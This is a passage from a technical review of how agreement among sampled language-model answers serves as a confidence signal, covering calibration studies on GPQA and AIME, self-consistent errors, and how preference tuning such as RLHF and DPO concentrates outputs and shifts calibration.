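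*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of turning a set of samples into a confidence between 0 and 1. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. The entropy score divides the entropy of the answers by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of distinct answers, and subtracts the result from 1. First-second distance is the share of the most common answer minus the share of the second most common.

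For the bike problem, agreement is 0.6 and first-second distance is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The entropy is 0.90 and its maximum for three answers is log 3, or 1.10, so the entropy score is 1 − 0.90/1.10, or 0.18. Other sets of ten samples give these values:

| Ten samples | Agreement | Entropy score | First-second distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, three and one | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Five and five | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
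| Nine and one | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| All the same | 1 | undefined (taken as 1) | 1 |

The entropy score is undefined for unanimous samples because its formula divides by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers, which is then zero, so users have to set the score to 1 by convention. The choice of score also affects calibration. If 60 per cent of answers with a six-three-one split are right, agreement is calibrated on them and the other two scores are far too low. First-second distance would be calibrated if 30 per cent were right.

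Lyu and colleagues drew 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4 on nine reasoning datasets. They computed three confidence measures from the samples, and all three had better average Brier scores than asking the model how confident it was. Agreement was the best measure for the open models without instruction tuning and for Codex, an OpenAI programming model. The other two measures did slightly better for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.221 with agreement and 0.205 with the entropy measure, while Codex's was 0.151 with agreement and 0.175 with the entropy measure.

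Lyu and colleagues suggest that RLHF may explain the difference, since only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained with it. That would fit with tuning pushing agreement too high, because first-second distance can never exceed agreement and the entropy score is usually lower than agreement. However, no two of their models differed only in RLHF, as the models also varied in size, training data and accuracy.

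A few samples are enough for a rough score. In tests with GPT-3.5, the Brier score improved sharply over the first three to five samples and usually levelled off after 15 to 20.

### A large test on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Kaihua Ding, July 2026) tests the majority share on questions that are hard for the models. It uses 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the samples, each taking 50 per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four-option questions, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

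Ding used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the share of samples giving the majority answer was related to whether that answer was right. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that the two rankings match. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was reliably above zero in all twelve, but left most of the variation in correctness unexplained. The table shows six of the twelve, all using prompts that didn't ask the model to reason step by step.

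| Model | Test | Mean majority share | Accuracy of majority answer | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPQA | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPQA | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | AIME | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | AIME | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | AIME | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, had the highest agreement among its samples on GPQA but was no more accurate than mini. Its mean agreement was 0.89 and its accuracy 0.48, a calibration gap of +0.41. This gap equals its ECE, so the model was overconfident at essentially every level of agreement. Its majority share was at least 0.8 on 77 per cent of GPQA results, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong. Mini reached that share on 62 per cent of the same questions, and 36 per cent of those answers were wrong.

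GPT-4.1's rank correlation is also weak partly because its scores cluster near the top. Three-quarters of them lie between 0.8 and 1, which makes it hard to separate right answers from wrong ones by score.

Agreement distinguished correct from incorrect answers better on AIME than on GPQA for every model, probably in part because AIME has more possible answers. A careless error on an AIME problem can produce any of hundreds of numbers, whereas a wrong GPQA answer must be one of three options. Even random guessing on GPQA would give the most common answer at least a quarter of the samples.

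Asking mini to reason step by step raised its GPQA accuracy from 0.52 to 0.58 and left its mean majority share almost unchanged, at 0.79. Its ECE therefore fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Here calibration improved because accuracy rose while agreement stayed where it was. (Models trained to reason raise separate questions about how errors concentrate.)

### Position effects and shared errors

Some of the agreement on GPQA reflected the order of the options. Ding took 48 questions, shuffled the options in two different ways and drew 50 new samples each time. A model that chose the right answer for its content should still choose it when its letter changes. Mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35 per cent of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56 per cent. Both models chose D about 15 per cent of the time, with or without shuffling, compared with 25 per cent for an even split.

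Repeated sampling with one fixed order cannot reveal this kind of bias, because the letters are in the same places in every sample. Mini's accuracy also fell from 0.50 to 0.29 after shuffling, but with 48 questions the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models, drawing ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Opus, the top model, had a mean majority share of 0.94 but an accuracy of 0.58, while Sonnet's accuracy was 0.63. Sonnet was also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.24 against 0.35, and its majority share correlated more strongly with correctness (rank correlation of 0.74 against 0.44). Ding calls this check exploratory because he could not control the temperature and the models reasoned internally even when asked for a direct answer.

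The GPT-4.1 and Claude models also shared some of their mistakes. When GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 38 per cent expected from how often each model picked each letter. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it appears. Some of the overlap may come from faulty questions, since Ding found a few GPQA items that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

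The main data have other weaknesses because they come from course assignments. Participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions they used. A small rerun with known versions gave the same pattern. Ding suggests that preference tuning may have concentrated the answers, but neither the main data nor the rerun can test that because they don't compare a model before and after tuning.

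Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed these results to find out why so many samples agree on wrong answers. For each question, they used all runs except one to estimate the model's accuracy and how often it gave each wrong answer. They then simulated the remaining run by drawing every sample independently from those estimates. The simulation reproduced 81 to 93 per cent of the agreement in wrong GPQA votes and 59 to 78 per cent in wrong AIME votes. For five open-weight models tested with a single fixed procedure, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

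Most wrong consensus can therefore be explained by the model tending to give the same wrong answer to that question. Taking more samples measures this tendency more precisely but doesn't correct it. The unexplained part on AIME may reflect differences between runs, perhaps because participants used different prompts. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues allowed the tendency to vary between runs, the simulation more than accounted for the unexplained part.

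### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers with an agreement rate of 1. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer, and an inconsistent error if any sample differs in meaning.

Among nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Larger models are therefore more accurate overall, but any method that looks for disagreement among samples misses a larger share of their remaining errors.

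Tan and colleagues then tested detection methods on each kind of error separately, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, which is slightly worse than chance.

The way the errors were selected partly guarantees this result. A self-consistent error has unanimous samples by definition, so its semantic entropy is about zero, the lowest possible value. The right answers were not selected for unanimity. If 92 per cent of them are also unanimous, they tie with the errors, and each tie counts as half. The other 8 per cent have higher entropy than the errors, so the method wrongly rates them as more likely to be errors, and these comparisons count as zero. The AUROC is then 0.92 × 0.5, or 0.46, and it could not exceed 0.5 however well the method worked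 on ordinary questions. Actual scores can differ slightly because the entropy was computed from new samples. The 0.88 is inflated for the opposite reason, since every inconsistent error has at least one dissenting sample.

The overall AUROC depends on how common each kind of error is. Because AUROC averages over pairs of right and wrong answers, the overall figure is roughly a weighted average of the figures for the two kinds. It is about 0.74 if a third of the errors are self-consistent, and about 0.67 if half are. A model's agreement can therefore become less informative just because it makes fewer inconsistent errors, even as its accuracy improves.

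Methods that do not use agreement also did worse on self-consistent errors, and the way those errors were selected explains less of this drop. The AUROC for the average probability of the answer's tokens fell from 0.82 to 0.63. The AUROC for a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to recognise wrong answers, fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

Tan and colleagues improved the probe by adding a second model. They gave Qwen2.5 14B the question and Llama's answer, trained another probe on Qwen's activations and combined the two probes' scores, which raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. This can work because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6 per cent of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. That figure is not directly comparable with the much larger overlap in Ding's data, because Ding counted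 only questions that both models got wrong and that had just three wrong options.

Some of the gain may come from the extra knowledge in the second model. When Qwen2.5 72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5 7B, the best combination gave all the weight to the larger model. Checkers with 3 billion parameters also helped, but much less. Both probes need labelled answers for training, so this approach loses the main advantage of agreement, which is that it needs no labels.

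### Consistency when the question changes

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) examines how many errors remain after keeping only consistent answers. The study tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of finance questions. Despite the title, the models answered questions rather than grading other models' work. The study measured consistency across altered versions of a question, such as paraphrases, translations and reordered options, rather than across repeated samples of the same prompt. Each score compares the answer to the original question with the answers to three variants.

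Of the 2,014 errors, 1,213 (60 per cent) had a consistency score of at least 0.8, compared with 90 per cent of all answers. If consistency had no connection with accuracy, the two percentages would be about the same.

| Consistency score | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. Discarding them would reduce the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent, but most of the errors would remain.

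Zhang, Gondara and Novikova argue that these errors are stable because their number hardly changes when the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1, but for multiple-choice questions the formula guarantees this. With four answers, one differing answer lowers the score to 0.59, so only unanimous answers can reach a threshold of 0.6 or higher. They also report that 77.7 per cent of the high-consistency errors, or 942, repeated exactly the same answer. The three multiple-choice sets also produced 942 of these errors, so the percentage probably reflects the mix of question types more than any property of the models.

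The comparison with GPT-4.1 is more informative because it shows that a threshold that works on one set of questions can fail badly on another. Highly consistent answers were wrong 5.8 per cent of the time on the finance questions, while answers with a majority share of at least 0.8 were wrong 48 per cent of the time on GPQA. The measures and models differ, but so does the difficulty of the questions. More than 90 per cent of the finance answers were right overall, compared with about half on GPQA.

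### Where agreement remains useful

Low agreement is often stronger evidence of error than high agreement is of correctness. When the answer changes from sample to sample, the samples cannot all be right, but an answer that stays the same may still be a repeated mistake. Agreement can therefore help identify which answers to check, but it does not verify the rest.

Agreement also compares reasonably well with other signals that need no labels. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that mini's majority share had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness. The correlation was 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its own answer being true. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance, and none of the three signals was reliable enough to use alone.

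Agreement is more dependable for deciding how many samples to draw. A system can stop sampling once one answer has a clear lead. In a simulation on the course data, this used an average of 19.8 samples per question, 60 per cent fewer than the full procedure's 50, with the same error rate. Stopping early works even when the leading answer is wrong, because the aim is only to reach the result of the full vote with fewer samples.

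Using agreement to choose between models worked less well. Ding simulated a system that answered GPQA questions with mini and sent those with low agreement to GPT-4.1, a more expensive model. Its accuracy peaked at 0.36, compared with 0.34 when the questions to send were chosen at random. Mini alone scored higher, at 0.40, because the system sent the hardest questions to GPT-4.1, whose samples agreed more but were correct less often.

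## Why would preference tuning make samples agree more?

Preference tuning shifts a model's probability towards the answers that score best, so its samples agree more. Whether those answers deserve more trust depends on why raters favoured them, which may be because they are right or because they sound familiar. The distribution that maximises the RLHF objective has an exact formula, which shows what happens in each case.

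### The distribution that training aims at

RLHF starts from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model, and searches for a distribution π over answers that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, averaged over answers drawn from π. π_ref is the reference model's distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all answers of π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The positive number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The solution is

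π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

*Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) gives a short proof. Dividing the objective by −β gives a quantity to minimise, the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives the average of log(π / (π_ref exp(r/β))), which equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so the minimum is at π = π*, where the divergence is zero.

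Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers, so tuning multiplies the odds of one over the other by exp(difference in reward / β). If every answer has the same reward, the odds don't change. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so small differences in reward change the odds a great deal. A difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 when β is 0.1, and by about 485 million when β is 0.01.

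Jiao and colleagues show that the same distribution results from drawing a very large number of answers from the reference model and keeping one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(r/β). At its optimum, then, RLHF selects among answers that the reference model could already give.

DPO targets the same optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves the formula for the reward to get r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of human choice, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels again. Developers can therefore fit the language model's probabilities directly to the raters' choices.

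### When raters favour familiar text

Suppose that part of the reward depends on how probable the answer already was:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + c log π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and c is a positive number. Since exp((c/β) log π_ref) is π_ref raised to the power c/β, the optimum becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + c/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Among answers of equal quality the last factor is constant. What remains is the reference distribution raised to a power above 1, which is tempering. If a model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then c = 0.2 and β = 0.1 give a power of 3, and the probabilities become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Agreement has risen although no joke is better than another.

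Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters reward familiarity, which they call typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people like text more, and find it more truthful, when it is familiar and easy to process. To test for the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, matching each pair on prompt and correctness rating. The response that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of c was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the reference and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

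The estimate of 0.57 can't go straight into the formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response and the estimate uses log-probability per token. Ignoring this would give a power of 6.7 at β = 0.1. If the per-token figure is an average over tokens, the equivalent c for a 100-token response is 0.0057, which gives a power of only 1.06 at β = 0.1 and 1.57 at β = 0.01. The data therefore support the direction of the effect better than its size. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality, so some of the preference for probable text may be a preference for clearer writing.

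Tempering can arise even when raters are unbiased. Jiao and colleagues consider a reference model whose probabilities already match human preferences, meaning they are proportional to exp(r). The reward r is then the reference log-probability plus a constant, so c is 1 and the optimum is the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.1 the power is 11, so tuning would sharpen the model severely even though it already had the right preferences.

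A tuned model may still be able to produce alternatives it rarely samples. Verbalized Sampling, the method Zhang and colleagues' paper is named after, prompts a model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. Tuned models kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas, when asked directly for a US state. But when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution, it gave probabilities close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request.

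Asking for probabilities may not be the reason the method helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that the method does about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers to simple questions after the plain request, and 87.2 per cent when the prompt also asked for probabilities. Either way, high agreement among answers to a direct question doesn't mean that the model can no longer give the other answers.

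### When the reward marks correctness

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(2), about 7.4. The table shows three questions with two possible answers each.

| Right answer's probability before | After | Agreement with greedy answer before | After | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.92 | Right both times |
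| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.7 | 0.76 | Wrong, then right |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.55 | Wrong both times |

On the first question, agreement rises because the greedy answer is right. On the third, a wrong answer falls from 90 per cent of the samples to 55 per cent, whereas tempering would have raised it above 90. In this example, changes in agreement are evidence of whether the greedy answer is right, and a smaller β would strengthen the effect. Setting β to 0.1 would multiply the right answer's odds by about 22,000, giving it nearly all the probability on all three questions.

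This reward does not necessarily produce calibration either. For example, a model might give its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 two-answer questions and be right on 60. At β = 0.5, training raises the probability of the right answer to 0.92 on those 60 questions and to 0.83 on the other 40. Agreement rises from 0.60 to 0.88 while greedy accuracy rises from 0.60 to 1, so a calibrated model becomes underconfident on the questions it trained on.

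On new questions, the model has no reward to guide it and relies on the features it learned to favor in training. Some of these may separate right answers from wrong ones, such as whether a calculation is consistent. But if the reference model's most likely answers are mostly right, making them even more likely also earns reward on most training questions. A model that learned only to do this would improve on its training questions, but on new questions where its most likely answer is wrong, it would give that answer more often. Ordinary preference data make the outcome even harder to predict, because raters can't always tell which answer is right.

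### Preference collapse

The reward in RLHF comes from people who disagree, and tuning can make the model nearly certain to give the answer that only a modest majority of them prefers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse and show, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, that it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

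Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer tea to coffee, and developers want the model to suggest tea 70 per cent of the time. With β = 1, a perfect reward multiplies the odds of tea by 7/3. If the reference model suggested tea 90 per cent of the time, the tuned model suggests it 95 per cent of the time, and if the reference model suggested it 10 per cent of the time, the tuned model suggests it 21 per cent of the time. Only an evenly split reference model would end up at 70 per cent, and one almost certain of either drink would stay almost certain.

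In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model often gave one response in a pair nearly all of the pair's probability. They suspect this happens because the responses differ in length, since every extra token lowers a text's probability. If so, some of this imbalance could occur even between two responses that mean the same thing.

A small β also concentrates the model's outputs. Slocum and colleagues show that the optimal policy raises the raters' preference odds to the power 1/β. If 80 per cent of raters prefer one of two answers, the preference odds are 4 to 1. With β = 0.1 and an evenly split reference model, the optimal policy favours that answer by 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one.

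Always giving the answer most raters prefer misrepresents the raters on a question of taste, but it may be what users want on a factual question, provided the majority is right. Matching the share of raters who prefer each answer would not make a model calibrated about facts, because that share is not the probability that the answer is correct. A useful assistant can also express doubt through its wording rather than by varying its answer. If a claim is 80 per cent likely to be true, replying "probably" every time is more helpful than replying "yes" in 80 per cent of samples and "no" in the rest, and it makes the samples agree completely.

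Both papers blame the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes it out,

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The first term, the entropy H(π), favours a wide spread of answers. The second, minus the cross-entropy, favours answers to which the reference model gives high probability. Slocum and colleagues weight the two terms separately, with λ for entropy and β for cross-entropy. The new optimum is the standard one raised to the power β/λ, so λ/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way. The DPO version repeatedly used the name Amelia in stories about a doctor. Sampling that version at temperature 1.4 produced other names, but also strings of non-words. Training with λ set to twice β produced varied names in readable sentences.

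Xiao and colleagues drop the reference model from the penalty and keep only entropy, which in theory makes the model match the raters' preferences exactly. But OPT-1.3B then produced text that barely read as language, because the entropy term also rewards nonsense, so they had to limit the change to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference model. With that limit, the mismatch with the reward model's preferences was 29 per cent lower for Llama and 41 per cent lower for OPT than with standard RLHF.

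*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward rather than to the KL penalty, which it says only resists collapse. The formulas support this, because without any penalty the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer, even if only 51 per cent of raters prefer it. The KL penalty is at fault only in that a penalty that rewarded entropy more would resist collapse better. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. But that probability could be one in a million, and such an answer would be very unlikely to appear in fifty samples.

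### The squeezing effect in DPO

DPO can also concentrate probability before training reaches the optimum, because it lowers the probability of rejected answers as well as raising that of preferred ones. Ren and Sutherland (2024) show in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer shifts probability mainly to whatever was most likely before. They call this the squeezing effect.

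Preference tuning would make samples agree more because of how a model computes probabilities. The model gives each token a score, called a logit, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. If four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last, a gradient step lowers that token's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected token lost less than 0.01, so nearly all of the top token's 0.10 gain came from the two middle tokens, which had not been rejected.

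Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred response, the rejected response and rephrasings of both all fell. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most probable token at every position in each preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

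This mechanism bears more directly on agreement with the greedy answer than the others here, because it raises the probability of the top token whether or not that token is right or preferred. The size of the effect in ordinary use is less certain, because the models were small, the training was long, and the top tokens were predicted along a fixed text rather than an answer the model had written itself.

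Squeezing is worst when other models or people wrote the rejected responses, because the tuned model then probably assigns them low probability. Ren and Sutherland reduced it by first training the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that DPO no longer pushed down responses that were already very unlikely. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's outputs beat those of the usual procedure in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and reduces it with an optimiser that avoids them.

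### Tempering tokens, whole responses and final answers

These mechanisms act at different levels. Squeezing acts on tokens, the optimum for familiar text tempers whole responses, and a reward for matching the majority of the model's own samples, which He and colleagues studied, acts on final answers. The earlier examples showed that tempering tokens and tempering whole responses can have opposite effects. Tempering final answers can differ from both.

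Suppose a model opens its response with X (probability 0.6) or Y (0.4). X has four possible continuations. Three lead to answer A, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and one leads to answer B, with probability 0.2. Y has only one continuation, which leads to B. Overall, A has probability 0.48 and B has 0.52. Greedy decoding picks X and then its most likely continuation, so the greedy answer is A. The table shows the effect of squaring and rescaling the probabilities at each level.

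| What is squared | Answer A (agreement rate) | Answer B | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Token probabilities | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Whole-response probabilities | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Final-answer probabilities | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Tempering tokens makes A the majority answer, while tempering whole responses favours B, because most of B's probability comes from a single response. The effect of tempering final answers doesn't depend on how many responses reach each answer, and it only increases the lead of whichever answer was already most common. The majority share rises in all three cases, but agreement with the original greedy answer rises only when tokens are tempered. Tuning may change the greedy answer, so a before-and-after comparison should record whether it did.

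### Is preference tuning really the cause?

A mistake helped spread the idea that RLHF makes models repetitive. In 2022, users of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 noticed that it answered "Are bugs real?" with nearly the same evasive paragraph in every sample, even at temperature 1. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97. Many people attributed this to RLHF, but OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated outputs without RLHF. A 2023 comparison found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, did not strongly favour 97. Across four prompts asking for numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models.

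That comparison doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause, because it covered few prompts and measured uncertainty about a single number. A model can have many options for the next word and still end every story the same way. The older model's behaviour also doesn't look like simple tempering. Tempering next-token probabilities preserves their order, but the numbers the older model chose most often had little to do with those the base models chose most often. Raising the temperature should also undo tempering, but at 1.4 the stock paragraph hardly changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense.

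Olmo 3, an open model family, allows a cleaner test because it has a published checkpoint after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 from the 7-billion-parameter versions. They measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between outputs, using a model that turns text into vectors. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

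| Stage | Think (reasons before answering) | Instruct (answers directly) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| RLVR | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left | 38 | 34 |

In the Think models, nearly all the loss of diversity came before preference tuning. Their supervised stage used about 2.3 million worked responses from only two teacher models, and a model that imitates such uniform text becomes uniform too. That left little diversity for DPO to remove. DPO removed much more from the Instruct models, whose supervised data came from more varied sources. The Instruct line is not an independent test, though, because its supervised stage started from the Think model and recovered some of the diversity already lost. A third line, which applied RLVR directly to the base model, kept 93 per cent of the diversity.

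DPO can therefore reduce diversity substantially, but most of the diversity gap between a base model and a finished assistant may come from the supervised stage. Neither line used RLHF with a learned reward model, so the results provide little evidence about that method.

Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs on maths problems, 57 to 64 per cent of the drop in diversity remained, so the rest came from producing fewer wrong outputs. The share that remained was less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and 83 per cent on a test of following formatting instructions.

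Voting gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from concentration. On the GSM8K maths problems, the base model's greedy answers were right 56 per cent of the time, and a vote over 16 samples added 24 points. The finished Think model scored 93 per cent, and voting added only 0.4 points. Voting among the base model's own samples therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap without further training. The other 13 points could come from new skill or just more reliable formatting. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting was less accurate than greedy answers for every model.

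Diversity stayed low when Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, so they conclude that changes at inference time can't restore it. Verbalized Sampling suggests that such changes can, but it involves prompting the model for several answers at once, whereas Karouzos and colleagues still requested only one.

The prompt format can also make samples agree more. Chat models receive each request inside a template, with markers that show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues find in *The Price of Format* that these markers make open-ended outputs more alike, even at high temperatures. Base models usually run without a template, so if a comparison uses one only for the tuned model, some of the measured difference will come from the template rather than from training.

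## What happens to calibration when preference tuning raises agreement?

On short factual questions, preference tuning usually makes calibration worse because it raises confidence more than accuracy. Base models are already close to calibrated on these questions, so they have little underconfidence for the extra agreement to correct. On maths problems solved step by step, base models start out underconfident, so higher agreement can bring them closer to calibration. Most of the evidence compares a base model with a finished assistant, so it doesn't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of instruction tuning.

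### Early evidence

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic mainly studied base models, which they found well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed lettered options. They also briefly checked models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These looked very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed their calibration on three evaluations.

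When the answer is a single letter, the agreement rate at temperature 1 approaches the probability of the model's top letter, so a calibration test of that probability also tests agreement. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.9 to 0.71 without changing the top answer. Because the same temperature worked on all three evaluations, RLHF may have done little more to these probabilities than a change in temperature would. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can undo.

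OpenAI reported a similar loss of calibration in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), using a subset of MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the finished model. The two plots don't separate the effect of RLHF from that of earlier stages.

In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the benchmark scores of greedy and sampled outputs but did not measure calibration. They ran each benchmark once with greedy decoding and 16 to 128 times with sampling at temperature 1. Greedy decoding usually scored higher. Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 67.6 per cent of GSM8K's maths problems with greedy decoding and 64.4 per cent on average with sampling. On the programming tasks in HumanEval, the figures were 58.5 and 31.8 per cent.

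In one example, Qwen2 7B Instruct's greedy answer to a GSM8K problem was right, but 89 per cent of 128 samples were wrong, so the agreement rate was at most 0.11. In the greedy solution, the model calculated that each karate class cost 6 dollars, then subtracted 6 from 10 to get the number of classes a boy could miss. This gave the right number only by coincidence, so the low agreement was a fair warning about the reasoning.

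Song and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained further with DPO and similar methods. On four benchmarks, the tuned models' scores varied less from run to run, as they would if agreement had risen. But the spread of scores is a poor measure of agreement. A model that alternates between two wrong answers scores zero each time, so its score doesn't vary. The spread also shrinks as accuracy moves away from 50 per cent. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, independent sampling can't produce a standard deviation above 1.4 points, yet the standard deviation for the model before this training was 2.5, so something other than chance in individual answers must have varied between runs.

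### Why log loss favours calibration

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, including instruction tuning, both minimize log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why this should make the majority share calibrated even though nobody trains for that.

Suppose a model has a majority share of 0.7 on some set of questions, but its majority answer is right on only 60 per cent of them. The model could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of the majority answer by some factor e^τ and rescaling. If c is the majority share and a is the accuracy, the average loss changes by

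log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a, so a small adjustment lowers the loss unless confidence equals accuracy. In the example, the best factor is 0.64, which lowers confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question, using natural logarithms. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated on its majority answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its log loss.

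Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training finds such improvements when a model can easily learn them, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The assumption is plausible because developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training past that point, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

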